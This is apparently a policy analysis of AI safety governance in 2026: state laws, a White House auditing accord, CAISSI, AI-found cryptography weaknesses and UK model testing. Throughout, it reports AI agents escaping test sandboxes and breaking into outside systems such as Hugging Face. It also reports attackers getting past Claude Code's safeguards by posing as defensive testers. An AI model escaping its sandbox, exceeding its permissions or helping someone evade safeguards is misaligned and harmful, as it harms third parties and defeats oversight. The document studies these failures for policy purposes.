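Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, took a quicker route in October by writing to the administration. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they want CAISSI to lead work on measurable standards, including standards for the places where companies train and test their models. These would cover agents that escape a test, enter outside systems or exceed their permissions. The standards would therefore address the failures that led to the Hugging Face attack, whereas a reporting law only brings such failures to light afterwards.

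The senators also want CAISSI, the national laboratories and the Energy Department to serve as federal testing sites. The government would use these sites to test models for cyber capabilities, help with biological or chemical weapons, threats to infrastructure, and attempts to escape a sandbox or break rules. Universities, independent researchers and qualified companies could also test models.

They want more testers because AI companies now choose who examines their unreleased models. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in September that his organisation had investigated the break-in after OpenAI invited it to, and that nondisclosure agreements restrict what researchers may discuss. He also warned that companies largely rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Federal sites could make testers less dependent on invitations, but only if companies had to hand over their models.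 The letter cannot oblige the administration or the companies to act.

### What federal preemption would remove

Preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In November 2025 some members of Congress tried to add a preemption clause on AI to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general objected that states must be free to use existing laws and write new ones, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress passed the bill without the clause.

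The effect of any future clause would depend on its wording. A clause aimed at state rules for AI developers could remove the published frameworks, the incident deadlines, the summaries of internal risk and California's whistleblower protections. Laws that apply to every business, such as those on deceptive practices, public nuisance and data breaches, would be more likely to survive. California's suit against OpenAI relies on laws of this kind. A broader clause could stop states from applying even those laws to AI.

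Companies have a fair argument for a single national rule, because fifty different deadlines would add a lot of paperwork and little safety. So far, the differences between state laws are small. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The greater danger is that Congress overrides the state laws without putting anything comparable in place, which would leave reporting to the companies again.

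Both acts contain a milder solution. Each state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as its own, and developers may then comply by following the federal rules. New York would still want copies of the reports. A developer that chose this route and broke the federal rules would also violate state law, so a state could make voluntary federal guidance enforceable against companies that chose to follow it. The secret framework under Executive Order 14409 is unlikely to be designated, because it reportedly has no process for publicly reporting incidents.

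### Incident reports from critical infrastructure

State AI laws require developers to report incidents, while ordinary cyber incident rules require the victim to report them. The main federal law of the second kind is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. It directs CISA to require companies in sectors such as energy, water and health care to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later postponed its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026.

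CIRCIA would apply equally to attacks by AI agents and attacks by people. If runaway agents shut down a water company's control system, the water company would have to tell CISA, whether or not anyone died. The developer of the agents would have no duty under CIRCIA unless it was also a covered company that had suffered an incident. Hugging Face would have had to report only if it met the rule's definition of a covered company, which a model-sharing platform might not.

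Reports from both the developer and the victim would be more useful than either alone. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI had to discover for themselves that they were investigating the same attack. An agency with a report from each could have made the connection for them, but the developer's report would go to a state office and the victim's to CISA. California lets its officials forward reports to the federal government, so the federal government could have both if those officials chose to send the developer's.

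### The effect on independent researchers

These laws put no duties on security researchers, but they may still make their work harder. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examined ten bills in seven states. Four of the bills had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers, found that the bills create no offences for researchers but also no safe harbour for authorised, good-faith research done with a frontier model.

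The problem comes from the developer's duty to plan for cyberattacks. Suppose a hospital hires a tester to break into its booking system, and the tester asks a model for help with an exploit. The developer loses little by refusing, but if it helps and the user turns out to be a criminal, an attorney general might later ask why its framework allowed that. The threshold of 50 deaths gives the tester little protection, because developers filter requests by the worst harm a capability might cause.

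Disclose.io presents this as an inference and acknowledges that AI companies refused such requests before any of the bills existed. Hugging Face's staff had their requests for help with attack logs blocked, which shows that refusals can hurt defenders but not that a state law caused them. Testing the claim would require comparing refusals of the same legitimate requests before and after a law took effect.

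A law's wording could reduce the problem. Michigan's bill covers any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by" a model, whether or not the system's owner gave permission. California's definition covers attacks without meaningful human oversight, which excludes a tester who directs each step but could include an automated scanner on an authorised job. Connecticut defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, or beyond it, that impairs data or a system, so it excludes a hired tester who stays within the agreed limits. Disclose.io recommends Connecticut's wording to other states, but notes that a developer could still treat the tester's request as misuse.

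A safe harbour could do that, but the main objection is that attackers would use it as cover. The worry is realistic, because the Chinese state-sponsored group that misused Claude Code got past its safeguards partly by claiming to do defensive testing for legitimate security companies. If the law made developers accept such a claim without checking it, other intruders would make it too. Even a safe harbour that protected only against lawsuits could let an intruder who was caught claim that he had been doing research.

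Legislators could answer much of this objection by protecting only people who can prove they had permission. A tester could show a signed agreement listing the systems and dates it covers. Testers would lose protection if they went beyond the agreement, stole data or kept a flaw secret to sell it. OpenAI and Anthropic already check identities for their trusted access programmes. Proof is harder for a volunteer who tests widely used software on her own computer, because she has no client to vouch for her. She needs no permission to test her own copy, but she can't easily prove to a model that the copy is hers.

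Members of the public, including outside researchers who study AI models, can report critical safety incidents through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public. SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation but not outside researchers, so a developer could close a researcher's account for breaking its terms of use while she was documenting an incident.

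EFF's framework starts with AI developers' own security. McKinney and Python argue that developers skipped basic precautions when they tested frontier models on internet-connected systems, and that long-established practices would probably have prevented the break-ins at Hugging Face and an Australian health-care website. The weak isolation and unused monitoring software in OpenAI's tests largely support their argument. A law based on it would require developers to isolate and monitor their tests, but would give them no new reason to refuse a hospital's security tester.

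## The White House accord and its outside auditors

On 29 September 2026, six companies promised President Trump that they would hire outside auditors, which California's SB 53 does not require.

The accord is one page long, plus a page for signatures, and Trump published it on his own social network, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which the White House now lists under its parent company, SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

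### Four layers and five dates

Each company committed to "four layers of controls and audits", according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which reprints most of the text. The first layer is internal controls, which are the company's own rules and software for monitoring what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats during training and deployment. Companies must also ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino notes that this wording followed a summer in which models escaped from test environments, including four cases Anthropic had reported of Claude models entering other organisations' systems.

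In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. In the third, an external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. The fourth is a committee of independent directors, which receives reports from everyone else and ensures that the company acts on them. The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

American public companies already have their accounts checked in much the same way. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, managers maintain controls over financial reporting, an outside auditor examines the accounts, and a committee of independent directors hires that auditor. The act also created a board to set auditing standards, inspect audit firms and punish bad ones, but the accord has no equivalent.

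The accord also had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the five they agreed on.

| Layer | Deadline | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | Whether all six companies will use the same minimum |
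| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Whether it can stop a test or a release |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | When it must finish, and who sees its report |
| Board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | Which directors count as independent |

The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before the standards those auditors would test are due. The directors could meet on the day the standards are due, probably with little audit evidence to review. An auditor could spend that month helping to write the standards, but it would then be judging its own work.

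The White House has described the auditor's job in two ways. In the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls work. In the December statement, companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A firm that monitors the models every day is part of the controls, so someone else would need to audit it.

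### What an auditor could check

If an auditor had visited OpenAI on 1 July 2026, four days after on-call staff let the hacking test continue despite an alert, the auditor would have started by checking whether the controls were designed to prevent harm if everyone followed them. The auditor could have spotted the weak isolation on a network diagram, without running a model.

The auditor next tests whether the controls work in practice by taking a random sample of past alerts and checking what staff did about each one. If staff wrongly ignored one alert in twenty, a sample of 25 would have a 72 percent chance of including at least one of those failures, and a sample of 60 would have a 95 percent chance. If they ignored only one in a hundred, a sample of 60 would miss the problem slightly more often than not. Sampling is therefore good at finding frequent failures but can easily miss a rare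 one, and one may be enough to let an agent out of its sandbox. The auditor could also test the sandbox directly, for example by running a harmless program inside it that tries to reach the internet.

OpenAI had not used its monitoring software on those tests, so a sample of alerts would not include them. The auditor would therefore also need a list of every test the company ran and the monitoring that applied to each.

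Finally, the auditor can compare the company's public claims with its records. Before the attack on Hugging Face, an auditor who had read the June alert and the staff's response could have warned the directors to doubt the public assurances that now feature in California's lawsuit.

Security auditors already do similar work in SOC 2 examinations, which many business customers require from cloud companies. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over several months. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new service that combines SOC 2 with a certification called AIUC-1. The service includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly tests suit AI better than an annual visit because a company may replace its model several times a year.

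### What the companies can decide for themselves

The auditor establishes whether controls "are operating as intended", a phrase quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). However, the company decides how its controls are intended to operate. OpenAI deliberately switched off its hacking safeguards for the July tests, and an auditor who checked only whether OpenAI had followed its own plans might not have objected. The minimum standards due in January could solve this problem if they are demanding, but the White House calls them "internal standards", so each company may be able to write its own.

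A common standard would be hard to write quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting in June on a different proposal for federal AI rules, found that there was no agreed method for evaluating even cyber capability. Auditors don't need such a method to check whether staff answered an alert, but without one it is harder for them to judge whether a model was too dangerous for the controls around it.

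The accord does not define independence either. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's controls and then writes a favourable report on them. She also warns that an auditor can agree to examine very little, and that customers may then mistake a narrow finding for approval of the whole system. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and would gain from rules that favoured accredited firms, but her argument is sound. She concedes that audit experience alone does not qualify anyone to judge a frontier model. Technical evaluators understand them better, but there are few such evaluators, and they need the AI companies' permission to study unreleased models.

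How much an audit finds could depend on that permission. OpenAI had a say in both METR's questions and its report. An accord auditor will need to choose its own samples, see original logs instead of summaries, and talk to the staff who were on call. The companies have not publicly promised any of this.

The companies have not promised to publish the audit results either, although the accord says the four layers will give customers and the public confidence. Publishing a full report would be unwise while attackers could still use the weaknesses it describes. But a company could safely publish the auditor's name, which systems the auditor examined and left out, and how many serious problems remain open. Without this information, outsiders could not tell a thorough audit from a token one.

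It is unclear whether a company that fails an audit would face any penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced way to enforce it. The internal team and the directors are supposed to get problems fixed, but a company could still release a new model right after failing its audit.

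The promises may still have some legal force. A company that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor could face a claim under the laws on deceptive business practices, which California is already using against OpenAI. The December deadlines have made such claims more practical, because a missed date is easier to prove than a breach of a promise to have "robust" controls. Federal action looks less likely. Duball noticed that Trump's list of agencies that would deal with misuse of AI left out the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal law on deceptive practices.

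### How this differs from earlier testing

Outsiders already tested some of the signatories' models. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to US government testing in August 2024, and Google DeepMind and xAI followed in May 2026. Meta and Nvidia promised outside red teaming under the 2023 White House commitments, which xAI never signed. According to Nolan, Meta and Nvidia also attended the August 2026 White House meeting on the prerelease testing framework.

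These arrangements mostly concern models. A tester measures how well a model hacks, or how easily someone can break its safeguards, and the score doesn't depend on whether the developer's staff respond to alerts. Under the accord, outsiders would examine the developer. METR's work on the Hugging Face attack is the closest precedent, but METR did not judge OpenAI's safeguards or response. If the new auditors judge safeguards and responses at all six companies, even in private, it will be a real change.

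Nvidia may find the promises hardest to apply. It is mainly a chip maker and releases the weights of many of its own models. The accord covers monitoring during deployment, but Nvidia cannot monitor a model that a customer has downloaded. Its auditor could examine how Nvidia tests a model before release but would have little to examine afterwards.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force on 4 October, five days after the accord, and named it the Super Intelligence Force. He said it would "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. He used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the auditing of public companies. The vice chairs are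 Emil Michael, who leads on technology at the Pentagon, Scott Kupor, whom Trump put in charge of the federal personnel office in 2025, and Andrew Ferguson, whom he made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission that year.

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the group adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. That period ends in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the companies' last deadline. The members also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability". The advisers could address the accord's unanswered questions about auditors in that part of the report.

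On 12 November the task force discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relies on Reuters, reports that the members adopted no rule or new protection. Michael also described progress on national standards for how AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information.

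The task force can ask companies to report incidents, but it would need Congress to shield them from most lawsuits, and the 2015 information-sharing law was close to expiring. CIRCIA is meant to require companies to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Security and Technology complained in June that, four years after Congress passed it, regulators still had not settled which incidents must be reported. Voluntary reports could help until they do, and could also cover attacks too small for the compulsory rules.

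CISA is the obvious agency to receive such reports, but Geller found it "nowhere to be seen" in the new project. The task force has subcommittees on working with infrastructure operators and on incident reporting, and CISA already does both jobs. Clayton can still ask CISA for help, so its absence doesn't prove that officials have shut it out. But an operator that wants to report an attack now has to consider CISA, Gold Eagle at the Treasury, and a group led by the head of the intelligence agencies, to whom some operators will hesitate to describe their weaknesses.

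### The independence of CAISSI

The government's main civilian testers of AI models work at CAISSI, whose initials now stand for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 8 November the Associated Press reported, citing unnamed sources, that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News, which carried the story as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), noted that the request raised concerns about the centre's independence.

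CAISSI never had much formal independence. It is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss. White House officials have legitimate reasons to want its results quickly, since Executive Order 14409 gives several of them a role in assessing new models.

Moving CAISSI informally is a problem because it may leave no record of a request to delay or soften a finding. If the president moved it by a published order, Congress and the companies would know who gave its staff instructions. The White House has quarrelled publicly with Anthropic and praised other developers, so people could reasonably doubt a bad score for Anthropic or a good one for a rival, even if the testers had done everything properly. Companies might also become less willing to show CAISSI unreleased models.

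This affects the audits too, because CAISSI would be a natural choice to write a common standard for them. In June the Institute for Security and Technology criticised a plan for the centre to develop its evaluation methods with the companies it would assess. There are now doubts about CAISSI's independence from the White House as well as from the industry. Publishing the standard with a record of who asked for which changes would partly address both.

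### Whether pledges delay legislation

The best argument for the accord is that no alternative was close. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the ideas in an earlier congressional report on AI had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology, and that consensus was "elusive". The companies signed less than three months after the Hugging Face attack and gave themselves three more months to hire auditors, a pace Congress rarely matches. Zuckerberg called the accord a start, as did Amodei, who has pushed harder than the other signatories for slower development.

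The administration also prefers this approach on principle. The vice president praised its policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump argued that the models are so complex that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into them. Outsiders do need expertise, but METR's investigators did so at OpenAI once they had access to the evidence, and a law could guarantee that access.

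Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The race is a good reason to doubt a voluntary system. A company that hires a strict auditor may have to postpone a launch while a competitor with a lenient one goes ahead. Companies that didn't sign the accord don't have to wait for an audit at all. A law could hold all of them to the same minimum standard.

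On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. The accord's second layer, an internal team, would have done little good if executives had ignored it too. The board committee could be more useful if the team and the auditor can report to it without going through the chief executive.

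It is harder to show that the accord has delayed any law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the accord as if it had settled the matter. Legislators who oppose regulation can now cite the accord, but Trump opposed new AI legislation before the signing, and Congress was already stuck. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". State legislators have not waited. California's Assembly Bill 1 appeared in December, after the accord.

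Courts may act sooner than Congress. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, brought under California's computer-crime law by a law firm and the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Plaintiffs in such a case would want any audit report that had warned of weak isolation before the attack. Companies therefore have a reason to give their auditors a narrow task, or to hire them through lawyers and try to keep the findings confidential. Legislators could stop companies from narrowing audits to avoid damaging findings by making audits compulsory and setting their minimum scope.

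## Secret findings about weaknesses in cryptography

In December 2026, US officials announced that AI companies had privately told the government about weaknesses in some of the cryptography now used to keep information secret and prove who sent it. The officials did not say which methods were weak. Audits and incident reports deal with failures inside one company, but no single company could fix this problem.

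### Why a weak method is harder to disclose than a bug

A browser maker can fix a bug with an update, but no single organization can fix a cryptographic method for everyone who uses it. Browsers, banking apps, messaging services and cryptocurrency wallets may all rely on the same elliptic curve, a type of equation that computers use to create and check keys. A weakness in the mathematics would make any program that relies on it weak, even if the program were perfectly written.

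The only fix is to replace the cryptographic method, which takes years. A standards body has to approve an alternative, programmers have to add it to their software, and both ends of a connection must support it before either can drop the old one. Some devices have the old method built into their chips. The usual 90-day disclosure period would run out long before most owners had finished replacing it.

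Replacing an encryption method also does not protect data that somebody has already copied. The NSA warned on 2 December that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later, according to a release quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Suppose a hospital must keep patient records secret for 20 years and needs three years to replace its encryption. Records it sends just before the change will stay secret for the required 20 years only if nobody develops a working attack in the next 23 years. Digital signatures, which prove who sent or approved something, are less exposed because a forger gains little once nobody accepts the old method.

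### The attack on HAWK

A weakness is easiest to disclose when nobody uses the affected method yet. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer would break most of today's public-key cryptography, so NIST has been choosing "post-quantum" replacements, and HAWK was a candidate. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours of work, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

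The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles an attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits would therefore cut the work from 2¹²⁸ operations to 2⁶⁴, a reduction by a factor of about 18 billion billion. Claude also sped up a known attack on a version of the AES-128 cipher with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the full ten. Neither result affected any system in use.

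The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that outsiders could easily check the HAWK attack. Anthropic could send them the code, and they could watch it recover keys from a weakened version of HAWK within hours. The AES result was harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but an expert still has to check that the theorem is stated correctly.

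HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to the news site PostQuantum.com. Green thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at this work, because engineers were just moving to new methods and could still gain confidence in them or drop them (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### The lattice papers

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography written by an internal Claude model. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and some lattice problems, such as finding the grid point closest to a given position, are extremely hard to solve. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on such problems. Computers use ML-KEM to agree on a secret key and ML-DSA to sign messages.

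The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time, which grows far more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets larger. For a problem of size 1,024, an exponential algorithm might need 2¹⁰²⁴ steps and a quasi-polynomial one 2¹⁰⁰. Even 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be too many to run in practice, and the attack needs a quantum computer that nobody has built.

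The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The group expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards. The other three papers support the security of some lattice systems.

NIST said on 3 December that it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that this statement appears to refer only to the published lattice work. The secret findings concern older methods that people use today, but readers could easily take the statement as reassurance about those findings too.

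### What governments and companies have confirmed

In a joint statement on 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not see an "immediate and widespread threat". British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery and said there was no immediate threat, according to a report in The Register that Tsai quotes.

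The NSA separately told owners of national security systems, which handle classified information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. They already faced a 1 January deadline under the NSA's list of approved algorithms, according to Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Under the accompanying guidance, operators were to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. All this is only advice for most private companies. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed it the same day, according to Paoletto in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

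The warnings rattled markets, as Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending*. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly reported them to the government. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

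The companies restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years ahead of their original schedule. The earlier schedule costs them money, which makes it better evidence of how seriously they take the problem than their reassuring wording.

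### What the press has reported

*AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a New York Times report from 7 December that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography. Anthropic had reportedly known about it since at least October, and OpenAI replicated the finding in November.

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, had already reached a similar conclusion from the NSA's guidance. He inferred from the algorithms the agency had flagged that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He also argued that the attack must work on ordinary computers, since a new quantum algorithm would not be a serious threat without a big advance in quantum hardware, and nobody had mentioned such an advance. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256, one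 of the most common of these curves, was "broken". But cryptographers call a method broken when an attack takes less computation than expected, even if the attack is still impractical.

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. That could explain why officials are urging haste while denying an immediate threat.

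The companies have also not confirmed the reported request to stop work. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the New York Times wrote on 3 December that the NSA had asked the two companies weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' joint statement two days later did not mention a pause. VandeHei could not determine whether every company had complied, but Reuters reported that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November.

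Reuters' two unnamed sources also said the NSA was considering lasting restrictions (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Under the restrictions listed in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026), people doing sensitive code-breaking work at AI companies would need government security clearances, commercial users would be less able to search for weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA would see significant findings first. On 8 December, the NSA pushed back on the reports of a pause and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

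### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The NSA's two roles conflict here because a weakness that endangers American secrets could also help the agency read foreign ones. The US government has a procedure for such conflicts, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the competing interests of different agencies.

An agency that learns of a secret flaw submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. Other agencies with an interest respond, and a board of representatives from across the government, including the Commerce Department and the CIA, decides, by vote if necessary. The NSA runs the secretariat. If the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it reconsiders every year.

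*Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosing flaws unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using them. President Obama had made disclosure the default in January 2014, according to Healey in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. Healey nevertheless concluded that the NSA had almost certainly kept flaws in Cisco, Juniper and Fortinet products that it should have disclosed. All three companies sell equipment that protects networks, including American ones.

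The process probably covers flaws that a private company's model finds, if the government learns of them. An earlier version, the U.S. government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015), expressly included flaws "disclosed to the USG by the private sector". The purpose clause of the 2017 policy omits this phrase, but it applies whenever the government "obtains knowledge" of a new and secret vulnerability, whoever found it.

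It is less clear whether the process covers mathematics. The 2017 policy refers to vulnerabilities "in information systems and technologies", and Soghoian thinks it probably doesn't apply to attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. A lawyer could argue that a browser using a weak curve is a vulnerable information system. But disclosure under the policy normally means telling a vendor, and no vendor is responsible for an equation.

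Even if the process applies, it binds only government agencies, so it cannot stop Anthropic from publishing its own discovery. Outsiders have no way to learn whether the board has considered it. Anthropic and OpenAI say they consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", so the decision seems to have been made in private talks.

The government disclosed part of the matter, which counts against the suspicion that it wanted to preserve the weakness for spying, because the NSA cannot warn American banks without also warning foreign ministries. Soghoian asks whether the NSA had found the same weakness years earlier and used it. Only people with access to classified information know, and there is no public evidence that it had. If it had, an earlier warning would have allowed a slower and cheaper replacement of the vulnerable cryptography.

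The reported plan to give the NSA a first look would make this gap in the rules matter more. The agency would learn of new mathematical attacks before anyone who could defend against them, and it might have no formal duty to consider disclosing them.

### Secrecy during repair and a pause in research

Withholding the details of an attack is easier to justify than halting the research. Owners of affected systems cannot replace their cryptography in a few weeks, and a published method would immediately help anyone who had stored encrypted traffic.

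Keeping the names of the affected algorithms secret is harder to defend. If officials told operators what to remove, they would give experts like Valsorda a strong hint. Attackers can also read announcements of such removals as easily as defenders can. For example, *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that on 15 March 2027 Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting P-256 keys belonging to certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites.

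Meanwhile, a bank has to guess what to replace first. Valsorda thinks that RSA, an older method, and the larger curve P-384 might serve as stopgaps. But Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that RSA is affected too. Soghoian fears that a rushed upgrade could take down important systems. NIST has promised a faster timetable for retiring old standards. By naming the weak methods in it, NIST could show system owners what to replace first without revealing how the attack works.

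Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. She argued in Fortune that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies cite her in their joint statement, and if they found the weaknesses separately, that supports her argument. The New York Times reported that OpenAI "replicated" the result, which would be weaker support because it is easier to find something when you know it exists. Either way, a pause at American companies does not stop a Chinese laboratory from looking for such weaknesses.

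Intelligence officials reply that China could steal the Americans' work, which is a serious concern. China can't steal results that nobody has produced, and pausing research for a few weeks could give companies time to secure their systems. But a pause helps less once security has improved, while the harm from lost research keeps growing.

Much of that harm would fall on the replacement algorithms. Governments are pushing for lattice-based standards, and the review panel expects attacks on lattice problems to improve. If ML-KEM has a serious weakness, defenders need to know before they finish installing it. Researchers caught HAWK's weakness in time because they were free to look for it. A broad pause would also have prevented the three papers that strengthened the case for some lattice systems.

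*AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry leaders and independent experts said research controls would hurt national security. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Requiring clearances would also exclude most foreign researchers, because the US government normally grants clearances only to citizens. Those researchers could continue the same work abroad, where the NSA would not see their findings first.

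## The United Kingdom's testing institute and cyber bill

The Trump administration at one point blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing the newest AI models, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The block shut out the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had helped test Anthropic's Fable 5 before its launch in June. By 12 October, AISI was testing new frontier models again.

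### How AISI gets access to models

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that keeping AISI's pre-release access to the most powerful models had taken weeks of talks with AI companies and the US government. His written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), mentions a royal gathering of developers at Dumfries House in Scotland and discussions at the UN General Assembly in New York. AISI, which has more than 100 technical specialists, was by then evaluating models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

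AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees and, in practice, the US government doesn't object. No British law in force lets it demand a model, delay a launch or order a developer to fix a weakness. Even so, Narayan told MPs in December 2025 that AISI had tested over 30 frontier models, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025). Developers that agree get expert testing and can tell customers that a government has examined their product. But a developer that expects a bad result can decline, and the public might never learn that AISI had asked.

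AISI also chooses which results to publish. It published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview on its website, and it also published one of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* concluded from the GPT-5.5 evaluation that hacking ability may be rising in several companies' models at once. AISI keeps other results internal, sometimes for a long time.

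### An evaluation that needed no permission

Anyone can test a model whose weights are public. After the Chinese model GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, AISI published its first public analysis of how far these open models trail the best closed ones at hacking. The analysis used narrow tasks, which test individual skills, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that take many steps to attack.

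GLM-5.2 was the most capable open model AISI had tested. On the narrow tasks it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On the ranges it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI therefore put the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, the time between each Claude model's release and GLM-5.2's. In internal evaluations, it had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

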